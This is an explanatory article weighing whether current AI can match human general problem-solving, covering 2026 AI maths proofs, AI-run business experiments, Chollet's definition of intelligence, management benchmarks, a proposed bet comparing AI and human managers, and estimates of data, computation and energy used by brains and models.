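# Can current AI match human general problem-solving, and how could a bet on AI managers test it?

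## What is the disagreement about, and why is management the test?

General problem-solving is the ability to handle new kinds of problems, including ill-defined ones, without specific preparation. Researchers disagree about how much of this ability current artificial intelligence has. One camp holds that the human mind learns and reasons by far better methods than today's AI, so AI will stay behind people on complex, open-ended work. The other holds that more computing power, more data and steady improvement make up for AI's worse methods. Both camps found support in the autumn of 2026.

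On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space is needed to turn a needle, and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-trusted assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems.

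Ten days after the Riemann proof, three frontier models (the most capable AI models available at a given time) each opened five small real businesses, with $1,000 of capital per business. They had no human help, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). The accounts in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show that all fifteen businesses lost money.

Help from human experts explains only some of AI's success in mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's comparison of two cases. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in early October came from a single prompt each. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, sees two ways to read the Riemann result. AI may be close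 to surpassing people at everything, or the ability that solved the hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, leaving models able to settle the hardest conjectures but struggling to plan a wedding.

### How a model becomes an agent

A frontier model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so it is close to zero for a confident right guess and large for a confident wrong one. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar, chemistry and bookkeeping because they help it predict text, without anyone programming them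 in.

A model trained only on prediction continues documents. Reinforcement learning then trains it to complete tasks. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the same numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that checks an answer or runs code. Programs cost little to run and grade consistently, so they can grade millions of attempts in mathematics and coding. A Lean checker is close to an ideal grader. It is much less clear how anyone would grade millions of attempts at a business decision, such as whether to open a second branch in Leeds.

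After training, the developer normally freezes the numbers, so a model that works on a job for a week does not change as an employee would. Whatever it picks up exists only in the text it is processing and in any notes it has saved.

A model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, which acts over many steps, developers connect it to a scaffold, which is software that supplies instructions, memory and tools. The scaffold sends the model a description of the job and the tools. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to open a web page or send an email. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to a record of the work so far, and sends that record back to the model for the next step.

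*GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an experiment in which Bottleneck Labs gave an OpenAI model a Mac mini with administrator rights, a bank account holding $250, a $100 virtual card, an email address and an iPhone app that already had 61 users. The company prompted it to grow the business as much as possible. In 24 hours the agent made 1,129 tool calls, took in 320.7 million tokens and earned no new revenue. That is about 284,000 tokens per call, as much text as a book or two, though most of it was presumably the same record repeated from call to call. A different scaffold or a better app might have changed the result.

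### Two meanings of "general"

When people call such an agent general, they may mean that it is good at many tasks, or that it is good at becoming good at new ones. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, built a definition of intelligence on that difference. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a task, a learning system, and a "skill program" that the system produces. During training, the system is given situations from the task, responds, gets feedback and revises its program. The evaluator then freezes the program and runs it on new situations, and its average score is its skill. Intelligence is the system's efficiency at turning its priors (what it started with) and its training experience into skill across a range of tasks, allowing for how much each task differs from what came before. If two learners start with similar knowledge and get the same practice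 on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

Chollet wanted the distinction because developers can produce skill through large amounts of training. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of it opening to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one already stored. Given unlimited examples, such a table could master any video game, but no one would call it intelligent.

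A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet himself does not offer this definition as the only true one. It is also awkward to apply to a frontier model, which learns first from trillions of tokens in training and then, once frozen, adapts within a single job to the instructions and documents the scaffold supplies. The same model can look very inefficient in training and fairly quick to adapt on the job.

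### Three claims in one

Much of the argument about AI and general problem-solving runs together three claims that need separate evidence.

The efficiency claim is that people learn and think more efficiently than AI. They need less experience to reach a given level of skill (sample efficiency), and their methods get more performance out of a given amount of data and computation (algorithmic efficiency). The limit claim is that AI's lower efficiency prevents it from doing some of the work people do. The permanence claim is that current methods (larger models, more data and more reinforcement learning) cannot remove that limit.

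The efficiency claim is the easiest to accept, at least for data, because a frontier model trains on many thousands of times more words than a child hears while growing up. That alone doesn't establish a limit on what the model can learn to do. Suppose a person masters a task after 1,000 examples and a machine needs a million. If the person gets through ten examples a day and the machine 10,000 a minute, the person takes 100 days and the machine 100 minutes. Chollet complained that skill gained through extensive training misleads researchers about intelligence, but someone who only wants the work done may be happy with it.

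Training AI in a skill is harder when nobody can manufacture the examples. Turning round a failing company takes years, and there are only so many failing companies. For work like that, the limit claim depends on whether skill acquired where practice is plentiful carries over to places where it is scarce. In 2019 Chollet thought the evidence suggested it does not. He described deep-learning systems, the family to which today's models belong, as able to generalise only close to the examples they had seen. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of that, since a proof nobody had found cannot have been in the training data. A defender of the limit claim can fairly reply that mathematics offers unlimited graded practice, so more results there would not show whether skill carries over to fields where practice is scarce.

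One can also accept that AI has a limit today but reject the claim that the limit is permanent. Chollet allowed that methods derived from deep learning might generalise more strongly, and asked researchers to show it by measuring generalisation directly rather than relying on victories at games. A former OpenAI researcha whom Fortune (2026) profiled in July holds a similar view. He thinks that the easy gains on checkable tasks are mostly gone and that models still cannot do judgement-heavy work, and he is starting a company to make datasets meant to teach them to do it. He has an obvious interest in being right, but his view is coherent.

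A contest between AI managers and human managers would mainly test the limit claim. It could not refute the efficiency claim, because an AI that learns inefficiently might still win if it had enough data. It would test the permanence claim only if it ran long enough to include models that do not exist yet.

### Why management

In 1958 the computer scientist Richard Friedberg, whom Chollet quotes, listed things a machine might one day do, including "solve mathematical problems with imagination" and "direct an organization". He thought people would have to either reduce such activities to an exact science or build machines that could manage without exact instructions. Mathematics has since turned out to be much easier to check than management.

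The Lean and Mathlib communities took about a day to certify the Riemann proof. They confirmed that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement and no other, and that the proof is valid. Even the first of these checks has no counterpart in a manager's work, because deciding what the organisation should be trying to do is part of the job. A manager's mistakes are also harder to undo. A model that takes a wrong turn in a proof wastes some computation and can start again from the same place, but a manager who has insulted the main supplier has to continue from a worse position.

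In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) tried to simulate the difficulties of management. An agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It acts through 34 tools for pricing, advertising, research, customer support and negotiation, and its score is the cash left at the end. Feedback comes late because revenue follows billing cycles, research projects take days or weeks, and a mistake may surface only later, as cancellations and a damaged reputation. Much of the company's situation is also hidden. The agent has to use sales records and social media posts to infer how satisfied customers are and what they would pay.

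Feedback is also noisy. The simulator randomly draws each day's number of new prospective customers from a Poisson distribution, so if the expected number is 25, chance typically moves the count by about 5 either way. If an advertising change raised the expected number by a tenth, the agent would need roughly a month of data before the change and another month after it to distinguish the effect from chance, by the usual standard of two standard errors. By then the market has changed, because customers' preferences drift, the economy goes through cycles, and competitors periodically raise what customers expect. Competitors also respond to the agent's choices. Broad product improvements help them catch up faster, while improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy.

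Chollet's distinction between skill and learning also applies to management. He accepts skill as the right measure when we only want a system to do the task as first specified, but finds it inadequate when the system must handle situations its makers did not plan for. Management consists largely of such situations. It also takes place over long periods. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has models run a simulated vending machine business for a year to test whether their decisions stay coherent over that time, which a one-hour task cannot show.

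Simulations leave out a good deal of real management. In *CEO-BENCH*, the goals conflict only mildly. Advertisements inside the product bring in money and annoy customers, but the score depends on cash. In a real organisation, owners, staff, customers and regulators want different things, and no formula ranks those demands. The simulated customers also follow fixed rules, and there are no employees who might become resentful, leave for a rival or hide bad news from their boss.

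A good plan is also weak evidence of good management. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) reports that the model screened 22 ideas, chose a service that would alert equipment sellers to coming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. He would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students. But he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, and he was unsure how it would handle the complexity of sales and marketing. Judging how well someone manages a company requires watching them run it, which takes much longer than the afternoon an expert needs to judge a plan.

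Human managers are not an ideal standard either. Chollet says the human intellect is poorly adapted to some problems, including planning more than a few years ahead. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) in June that after a year of watching an AI run an office vending machine, he doubted that people could do much better. That is his impression, and his company builds AI-run businesses. Testing it requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same task under the same conditions.

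### A bet on averages

An expected-performance bet is a bet whose payout depends on the size of a measured average difference, and not on whether one event happens. The phrase is a description, not an established term, though gamblers will recognise the idea from spread betting. For example:

Ana and Ben compare the average yearly profit of 100 AI-run shops with that of 100 similar shops run by people. Ana pays Ben $10 for every $1,000 by which the AI shops' average is higher, and Ben pays Ana $10 for every $1,000 by which it is lower.

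If the averages are equal, nobody pays. That break-even value is called the strike, and Ana and Ben could have set it at a different value. If the AI shops finish $5,000 ahead on average, Ana owes Ben $50.

A yes-or-no bet on whether some AI will run a profitable shop by a given date would be simpler to write, but it would reward persistence more than ability. If each attempt had only a 3 per cent chance of making money, 100 independent attempts would still produce at least one profitable shop about 95 per cent of the time, so Ben would probably win even if his AI managers were too unreliable to hire.

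## How much less data, computing and energy do people need than AI?

Much of the claim that people learn more efficiently than AI can be checked with arithmetic, without a contest between managers. People learn from far fewer words than a frontier model does. It is unclear whether they also use less computation, because the comparison is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. Which uses less energy depends on what one counts.

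### Data

By early adolescence a child has heard something like 100 million words, or about 21,000 a day for 13 years. That is a little over two hours of steady talk each day. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that started in 2023, limits training text to about this amount. Teams train language models on under 100 million words in one track and under 10 million in another, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) explains.

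Developers seldom publish how much text a frontier model trains on, but one can work backwards from the computation. A standard rule of thumb is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, which implies about 16 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 12 trillion words, or 120,000 times what the child heard.

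Estimating the training data for a 2026 model also requires guessing the ratio of tokens to parameters. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that about 120 tokens per active parameter may be the most efficient choice (large models use only some of their parameters on any one token). On that assumption, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would involve about 370 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens, about 340,000 times the child's words. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use 1.2 million times the child's words. These totals count a text again each time the developer reuses it, so the amount of distinct text may be much smaller.

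The BabyLM teams test how much a model can learn from the amount of language a child gets. In the 2025 challenge, the best system trained on 10 million words, as measured by standard language tasks, was a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), its designers changed which words they hid as training went on. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with predicting the next word. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). A separate contest, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), covers only Chinese.

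Doing well at BabyLM requires far less than matching a 13-year-old's abilities. One of its main tests, BLiMP, gives the model two nearly identical sentences and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. Others test simple facts about the world, or whether the model can keep track of which object is in which box. None requires planning. The contest therefore shows which training methods get more out of a small amount of text, but not how much general problem-solving a model could learn from a child-sized corpus.

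Board games make a neater comparison because we can count the games. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency*, which argues that the brain is close to the best that physics allows, estimates that a professional Go player plays about 40,000 games in ten years of training. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing itself, needed about 4 million games to reach champion level, a hundred times as many, if we correct an arithmetic error in the essay. Cannell describes 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which makes 400 million positions, but he writes 4 million and so concludes that AlphaZero needed only as many games as the professional. The corrected total uses his rate of 100 positions per game. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) cites a similar figure, 4.9 million games of self-play, for AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo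 Zero.

Cannell's case is stronger for image recognition. He reports that by 2021 the best image classifiers could match a trained person after seeing about 100 labelled examples per category. A person could look through that many pictures in a 40-hour week, though the classifier went over them several times. Both had already learned from unlabelled images, the person for years.

The comparison changes again if a person's data includes more than the words they hear by 13. Cannell assumes that people take in one word, glance or other unit of experience every fifth of a second, or 10 billion over 64 years. Llama 3.1's 12 trillion words are only 1,200 times as many. He also estimates that this experience, most of it visual, contains about 10¹⁵ bits. At his ten bits per word, the 45 trillion tokens of the 10²⁶ FLOP run contain about a third of that, so by this measure the person has had more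 data than the model. But bits are a poor measure of useful experience, because people blind from birth miss most of the 10¹⁵ bits and still learn to speak and reason well.

### Computation

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than 30 experts. He wanted to know how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do what a brain does, if it had the right software.

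He relies most on the mechanistic method, which counts signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. On average, a signal crosses each synapse between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce what each signal does, including its part in learning, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

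He checks this range in other ways. One takes the computing AI needs to do roughly the same job as part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. He treats the result as weak evidence that his range is not much too low. Another uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more FLOP per second than that.

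Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. He calls these figures back-of-the-envelope calculations and says neuroscientists have reached no consensus. The figures are also estimates of what would be enough, so a more efficient program might need much less.

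To compare a brain with a training run, one multiplies its rate by the time a person spends learning. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the human figure. Anthropic's models seem to need less. In a 5 December post in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a statement from the company that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that many used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov, who often comments on AI computing, replied that "most" does not rule out the biggest Claude models having used more. His guess for such a model, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

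The table shows each training run's computation as a multiple of a brain's over 30 years, based on the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's range.

| Training run | Brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (upper figure for most 2026 Claude models) | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP (Nesov's guess for the largest 2026 models) | 130,000 | 1,300 | 13 |

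If the brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, training a typical Claude model took no more computation than a 30-year-old's brain has used so far. If the brain needs 10²¹, which Carlsmith thinks is unlikely but does not rule out, the 30-year-old's brain has used 2,000 times as much computation as training Grok 4 did.

The AI figures are uncertain too, but less so. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives Epoch AI's error margins for its estimates as a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models, 10 for the middling ones and 31 for the speculative ones. Even the widest margin is narrower than Carlsmith's range, whose ends differ by a factor of 10,000.

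These ratios also go out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, while the time a person takes to grow up has not changed. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading model of 2020, with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the middle estimate for a person. GPT-3 was far less capable than an adult, so if the middle estimate is about right, people got much more out of each FLOP than AI did at that time.

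People may get by on so few words partly because their brains do much more computation for each one. At the middle estimate, the brain uses 10²⁴ FLOP while a person hears 10⁸ words before adulthood and many more after, which is up to 10¹⁶ FLOP per word. The 10²⁶ FLOP model uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per word of training text, some 3,000 times less. The true gap is smaller, because most of the brain's computation goes on seeing, moving and other tasks besides language.

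BabyLM has not really tested that idea, because its models are small. Its rules allow ten passes through the text and set no limit on FLOP, but a model with 100 million parameters uses only about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in ten passes over 100 million words. A brain at the middle estimate uses half a million times that much by age 13. Recursive transformers, which pass each word through the same layers several times, are one way to do more computation on the same text. A BabyLM model trained with as much computation and text as a child would test the efficiency claim much better than anything in the contest so far, but nobody knows how to use that much computation on so little text without the model memorising it.

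### Energy

A brain runs on roughly 20 watts. Over 10⁹ seconds that comes to 2 × 10¹⁰ joules, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours.

The commenter who suggested 120 tokens per parameter also describes a plausible large AI training run, in which 300 megawatts of chips work for three months at 40 per cent of their peak speed and perform a total of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That takes about 660 million kilowatt-hours, or 120,000 times what the brain used. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same equipment would use about 50 million kilowatt-hours, or 9,000 times the brain's total. If the whole body is counted, at about 100 watts, each ratio is one-fifth as large.

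However, a model needs training only once and can then do any number of tasks. Suppose it writes a report that would take a person four hours. The person's brain uses 80 watt-hours in that time. A model with 1.2 trillion active parameters needs about two FLOP per parameter for each token, or 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP. At the energy efficiency of the training run above, each token uses about 4.6 joules. If the model generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning and text, the report uses 13 watt-hours, a sixth of what the brain uses.

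This illustration uses round numbers, and small changes in its assumptions can reverse the result. Chips often run well below 40 per cent of their peak speed when they generate text, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. If they run at 4 per cent and draw the same power, the report takes 130 watt-hours, which is more than the person's brain uses. It is still less than the 400 watt-hours used by the person's whole body.

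Counting the energy used in training hardly changes this result if the model has enough customers. Spread over ten billion such reports, the larger training run adds about 66 watt-hours to each. Raising a person takes 5,600 kilowatt-hours, which adds 280 watt-hours to each report if that person writes 20,000 in a career.

Long agent jobs may use far more energy than a human brain. The agent that Bottleneck Labs put in charge of an iPhone app processed 320.7 million tokens in 24 hours. At 4.6 joules per token, that would be about 410 kilowatt-hours, while a human brain uses about half a kilowatt-hour in a day. This estimate is uncertain because the model's size is unknown and a provider can save energy by storing and reusing the record that the scaffold keeps resending. Even if storage cut the energy a hundredfold, the agent would still have used eight or nine times as much as the brain. It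 also earned no new revenue, so its energy use per dollar earned has no finite value.

### Hardware or software?

An energy ratio mixes two kinds of efficiency:

energy per task = energy per FLOP × FLOP per task

The first factor on the right measures the hardware, and the second measures algorithmic efficiency, which doesn't depend on the machine. At Carlsmith's middle estimate, the brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP, while the chips in the training run use about 1.9 × 10⁻¹². The ratio of 120,000 for training is therefore a hardware gap of about 90 multiplied by a computation gap of 1,300.

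For the four-hour report, however, the model uses less computation than a person. The brain uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in four hours, while the model writes the report with 2.4 × 10¹⁶, about 600 times fewer. This more than makes up for the model's worse hardware. A trained model can evidently be efficient at a familiar kind of task even though its training was wasteful.

Carlsmith's range affects how the training gap splits between hardware and computation, but not its total size. If the brain needs only 10¹³ FLOP per second, its hardware is no better than the chips, and nearly the whole gap is in the computation. If it needs 10¹⁷, the hardware gap is about 9,000-fold and the computation gap only 13-fold. So the more computing the brain does, the better its hardware is and the less remarkable its learning methods are.

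Cannell argues that the brain's hardware is excellent. He starts from the energy needed to handle a bit reliably, which is well above Landauer's minimum. Both brains and chips consist mostly of wiring, and a signal uses energy for every nanometre it travels. From the length of the brain's wiring and the rate at which neurons signal, he calculates that signalling needs about 1 watt. A synapse does something like a multiplication, and it has to move about 100,000 charged particles to do so with reasonable precision. This adds between 0.1 and 1 watt to the brain's total. He estimates that the brain actually uses 10 watts, which is within about a factor of ten of the minimum for a brain of its size.

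He explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than a computer's clock. Running faster takes more energy, and by his estimate a brain running at a computer's pace would need 10 megawatts and be hotter than the surface of the sun. He infers that by the time machines are as capable as people, conventional chips will have made most of the improvement that physics allows, leaving little room for a sudden leap beyond human level.

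Critics on the forum LessWrong objected that Cannell calculates the brain's temperature as if it lost heat only by radiation, when blood carries the heat away, and that engineers could cool a smaller, denser machine much more intensively. They also argued that AI doesn't have to run on 10 watts.

Cannell's argument hardly covers software, which is a bigger problem for using it in the debate about AI managers. He says he leaves out the methods people use to discover theories or think about investments. His evidence on the brain's circuits comes mainly from vision, where people recognise a scene in so few steps that there is little left to cut. Hiring staff and setting prices are not much like recognising a scene. In the discussion of his essay, Cannell replied that evolution shaped the brain's learning methods along with its hardware, so both are probably good. The critics pointed out that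 people differ enormously in what they can do with brains that use about the same energy. If the software were close to its limit in everyone, we would expect smaller differences. Cannell attributes them to differences in brain hardware that compound with differences in training and experience. That is possible, but it would still mean that what a brain has learned matters a great deal.

His own conclusions are also less discouraging for AI than they first sound. He thinks that if researchers fully understood the brain, they could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 graphics chips in a month, at a cost of about $1 million. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, that would take 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one-fortieth of the upper figure for most of the 2026 Claude models. On this view, AI's shortfall is mostly in its software and could be fixed.

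Other contributors to LessWrong have argued that brains are not much more efficient than computers in any way that matters. They object to the common practice of comparing the energy for training a model with the energy for running a brain, since training takes far more energy than running. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that took a billion times more computation to train than it needs for one picture. They then trace the energy back to the sun, arguing that solar panels turn sunlight into electricity 100 to 1,000 times more efficiently than farms turn it into food, which would cancel the chips' disadvantage of about 90 times. Some also count evolution as part of the brain's training.

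The first point is right, but people still use thousands of times less energy than AI when we compare training with training. The sunlight argument seems weak because it counts the energy used to grow the brain's food but not the energy used to make the computer's chips. Also, much of the electricity for data centres doesn't come from solar panels.

A simpler version of the argument uses the cost of electricity instead of efficiency. If a machine that thought like a person used 10,000 times the brain's power, it would draw 200 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $20 an hour, which is less than many managers cost. At the efficiency of the 2026 training run, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second takes about 1.9 kilowatts, which costs 19 cents an hour. Chips cost far more than the electricity to run them, but energy costs seem unlikely to keep AI out of management.

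No program yet turns 10¹⁵ FLOP per second into a person's abilities. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected this delay. He predicted brain-like computing power by 2020 but human-like AI only around 2030, because programmers would need the fast computers to develop the software (Dettmers, 2015). In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, above Carlsmith's whole range, but it could not do what a person does.

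### What to divide by

The ratio for words is the most reliable of these. A 2024 model was trained on about 1,000 times as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime, and the largest 2026 models on about a million times as many as a child encounters. People use more data than AI only if we count the bits that reach their eyes. The ratio for training energy is nearly as reliable, because calculating it doesn't require a theory of how the brain computes, but the ratio for computation is not at all reliable.

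All three also depend on what counts as training. The estimates above cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, although GPT-5's final run was smaller. Counting experiments makes AI look less efficient compared with people. But if a developer has to count its failed experiments, it seems fair to also count the training of people who turned out to be bad managers.

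The number of copies matters even more. A developer trains a model once and can run it in thousands of companies, while every human manager needs a separate upbringing. At the middle estimate, Grok 4's training used as much computation as bringing up 500 people, so beyond 500 managers, AI takes less training computation per manager than people do. That threshold could be as low as 5 managers or as high as 50,000, depending on which estimate in Carlsmith's range is correct.

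Copying a model helps less when the experience it needs does not exist yet. If a company's largest customer leaves in March, a thousand copies can analyze the loss at the same time, but they all have the same few weeks of sales figures to learn from.

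## What explains the gap, and can current methods close it?

If a person can learn more than an AI from the same few weeks of sales figures, how long that advantage lasts depends on its cause. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks the cause is generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. Models "generalize dramatically worse than people", he said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025).

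Sutskever gives the example of a model asked to fix a bug in a program. It fixes the bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when the user points out the second, and the two can keep alternating. Yet the same model scores well on difficult programming tests. Sutskever compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who practises for only 100 and also does very well. He and Patel expect the 100-hour student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the 10,000-hour student because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that developers choose training tasks that look like the public tests, which would raise scores more than ability.

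This is an experienced researcher's impression, and his company has raised $3 billion to look for something better. He has opinions about the missing principle but would not describe it. AI's new proofs are also hard to explain by repeated training on old competition problems. Other researchers have been more specific about what people have that models lack.

### Learning that never stops

Sutskever thinks the phrase "artificial general intelligence" has misled people into picturing a mind that can already do every job when it is first released. People know rather little and learn each job by doing it, so he would aim for something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who can become a doctor or a programmer. Patel adds that people are also easier to teach. A senior researcher shows a junior one some code and explains the thinking behind it, and the junior picks up the approach without anyone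 designing a graded curriculum.

Developers could keep training a model while it works instead of freezing its numbers. But each update changes numbers that the model also uses for other things, so heavy training on one company's affairs can damage what it knew before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. And if a model changes every day, nobody has tested the current version. Developers therefore update in batches and release a new model every few months. That may be good enough for skills that many customers need, but it doesn't help a company that wants its AI manager to learn why the Leeds branch keeps losing staff. For that, the manager would have to rely on written notes, which may not be enough.

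### Models of how things work

In 2017 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues proposed that people learn quickly because they build causal models, mental accounts of what is in a situation and what makes things happen in it. One of their examples was the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. After about 924 hours of play, DQN, a leading game-playing program of the time, scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two hours. The person sees objects, guesses which ones are dangerous and works out what the ice floes are for. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score. DQN would have needed extensive retraining to do this, because it had learned only which moves tend to lead to points.

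Pedro Tsividis and colleagues had found that people learn such games within minutes, and in 2021 they built a program that does the same. It is built on the assumption that a game contains several kinds of object and that things happen when objects touch. The program writes candidate sets of rules as small programs, calculates how probable each is given what has happened so far, and explores whatever is still uncertain. For example, if a blue block might be food or poison, it can find out by touching the block once. It chooses its moves by simulating what would happen under the most probable rules. On 90 Atari-style games, it learned about as fast as people did.

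The designers gave it two large advantages. It received a list of the objects on the screen, so it did not have to find them in the picture, and it already had the right concepts for this sort of game. Nobody has such a list for a company, and it isn't even clear whether "morale" should be one item on it or several.

The best reply to Lake and Tsividis comes from programs that learn their own model of a game. In 2021, EfficientZero, by Weirui Ye and colleagues, played each of 26 Atari games for two hours, about 1/460 of the time DQN had, and its median score beat the human benchmark. It used neural networks and planning, and it learned from the picture alone. So deep learning can become far more sample-efficient, at least in games where the score changes every few seconds.

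### Built-in rewards

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how brain-like AI might work, looks for an explanation in the feedback a learner gets. In his account, most of the brain starts out knowing almost nothing and learns from experience, while genes largely specify a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. That part produces rewards and penalties for things such as food, pain and other people's approval, so a child gets feedback all day without needing a teacher.

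A frontier model gets much less feedback in reinforcement learning. As Sutskever describes the usual procedure, the model may take thousands of steps before it submits an answer, and the score for that answer then serves as the feedback on every step. A value function, which estimates partway through how well the model is doing, would let it learn sooner. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows the move was bad before the game ends. Sutskever suspects that emotions partly serve as a value function in people. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

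Patel objected that the Chinese company DeepSeek had found such estimates hard to learn for reasoning, because there are so many routes to a solution. Sutskever expects researchers to solve this problem, and he concedes that a model can do anything without a value function that it can do with one, only more slowly. If so, built-in rewards help explain why people learn efficiently, but lacking them does not limit what AI can learn. Slowness matters more in management, though, because feedback comes late.

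Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, predicts that a different kind of AI will eventually replace language models and reach human level with very little computation.

### Theory before data

Two business scholars, Felin and Holweg (2024), offer the explanation closest to management. In *Theory Is All You Need*, they argue that AI predicts from past data, whereas people can form a belief the data do not yet support, work out what would make it come true, and run experiments that produce the missing data.

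Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly and concluded that people never would. Lord Kelvin agreed, and in 1903 the New York Times estimated that a flying machine would take between one and ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers studied the same birds and failures, but they asked how birds turn and why each attempt had failed. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. To solve lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes, and found that Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer who had died trying to fly, had overstated lift in his data.

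Felin and Holweg think the most important business decisions are rare, uncertain and specific to one firm. They also argue that if every company uses the same prediction machine, its advice is unlikely to give any of them an advantage.

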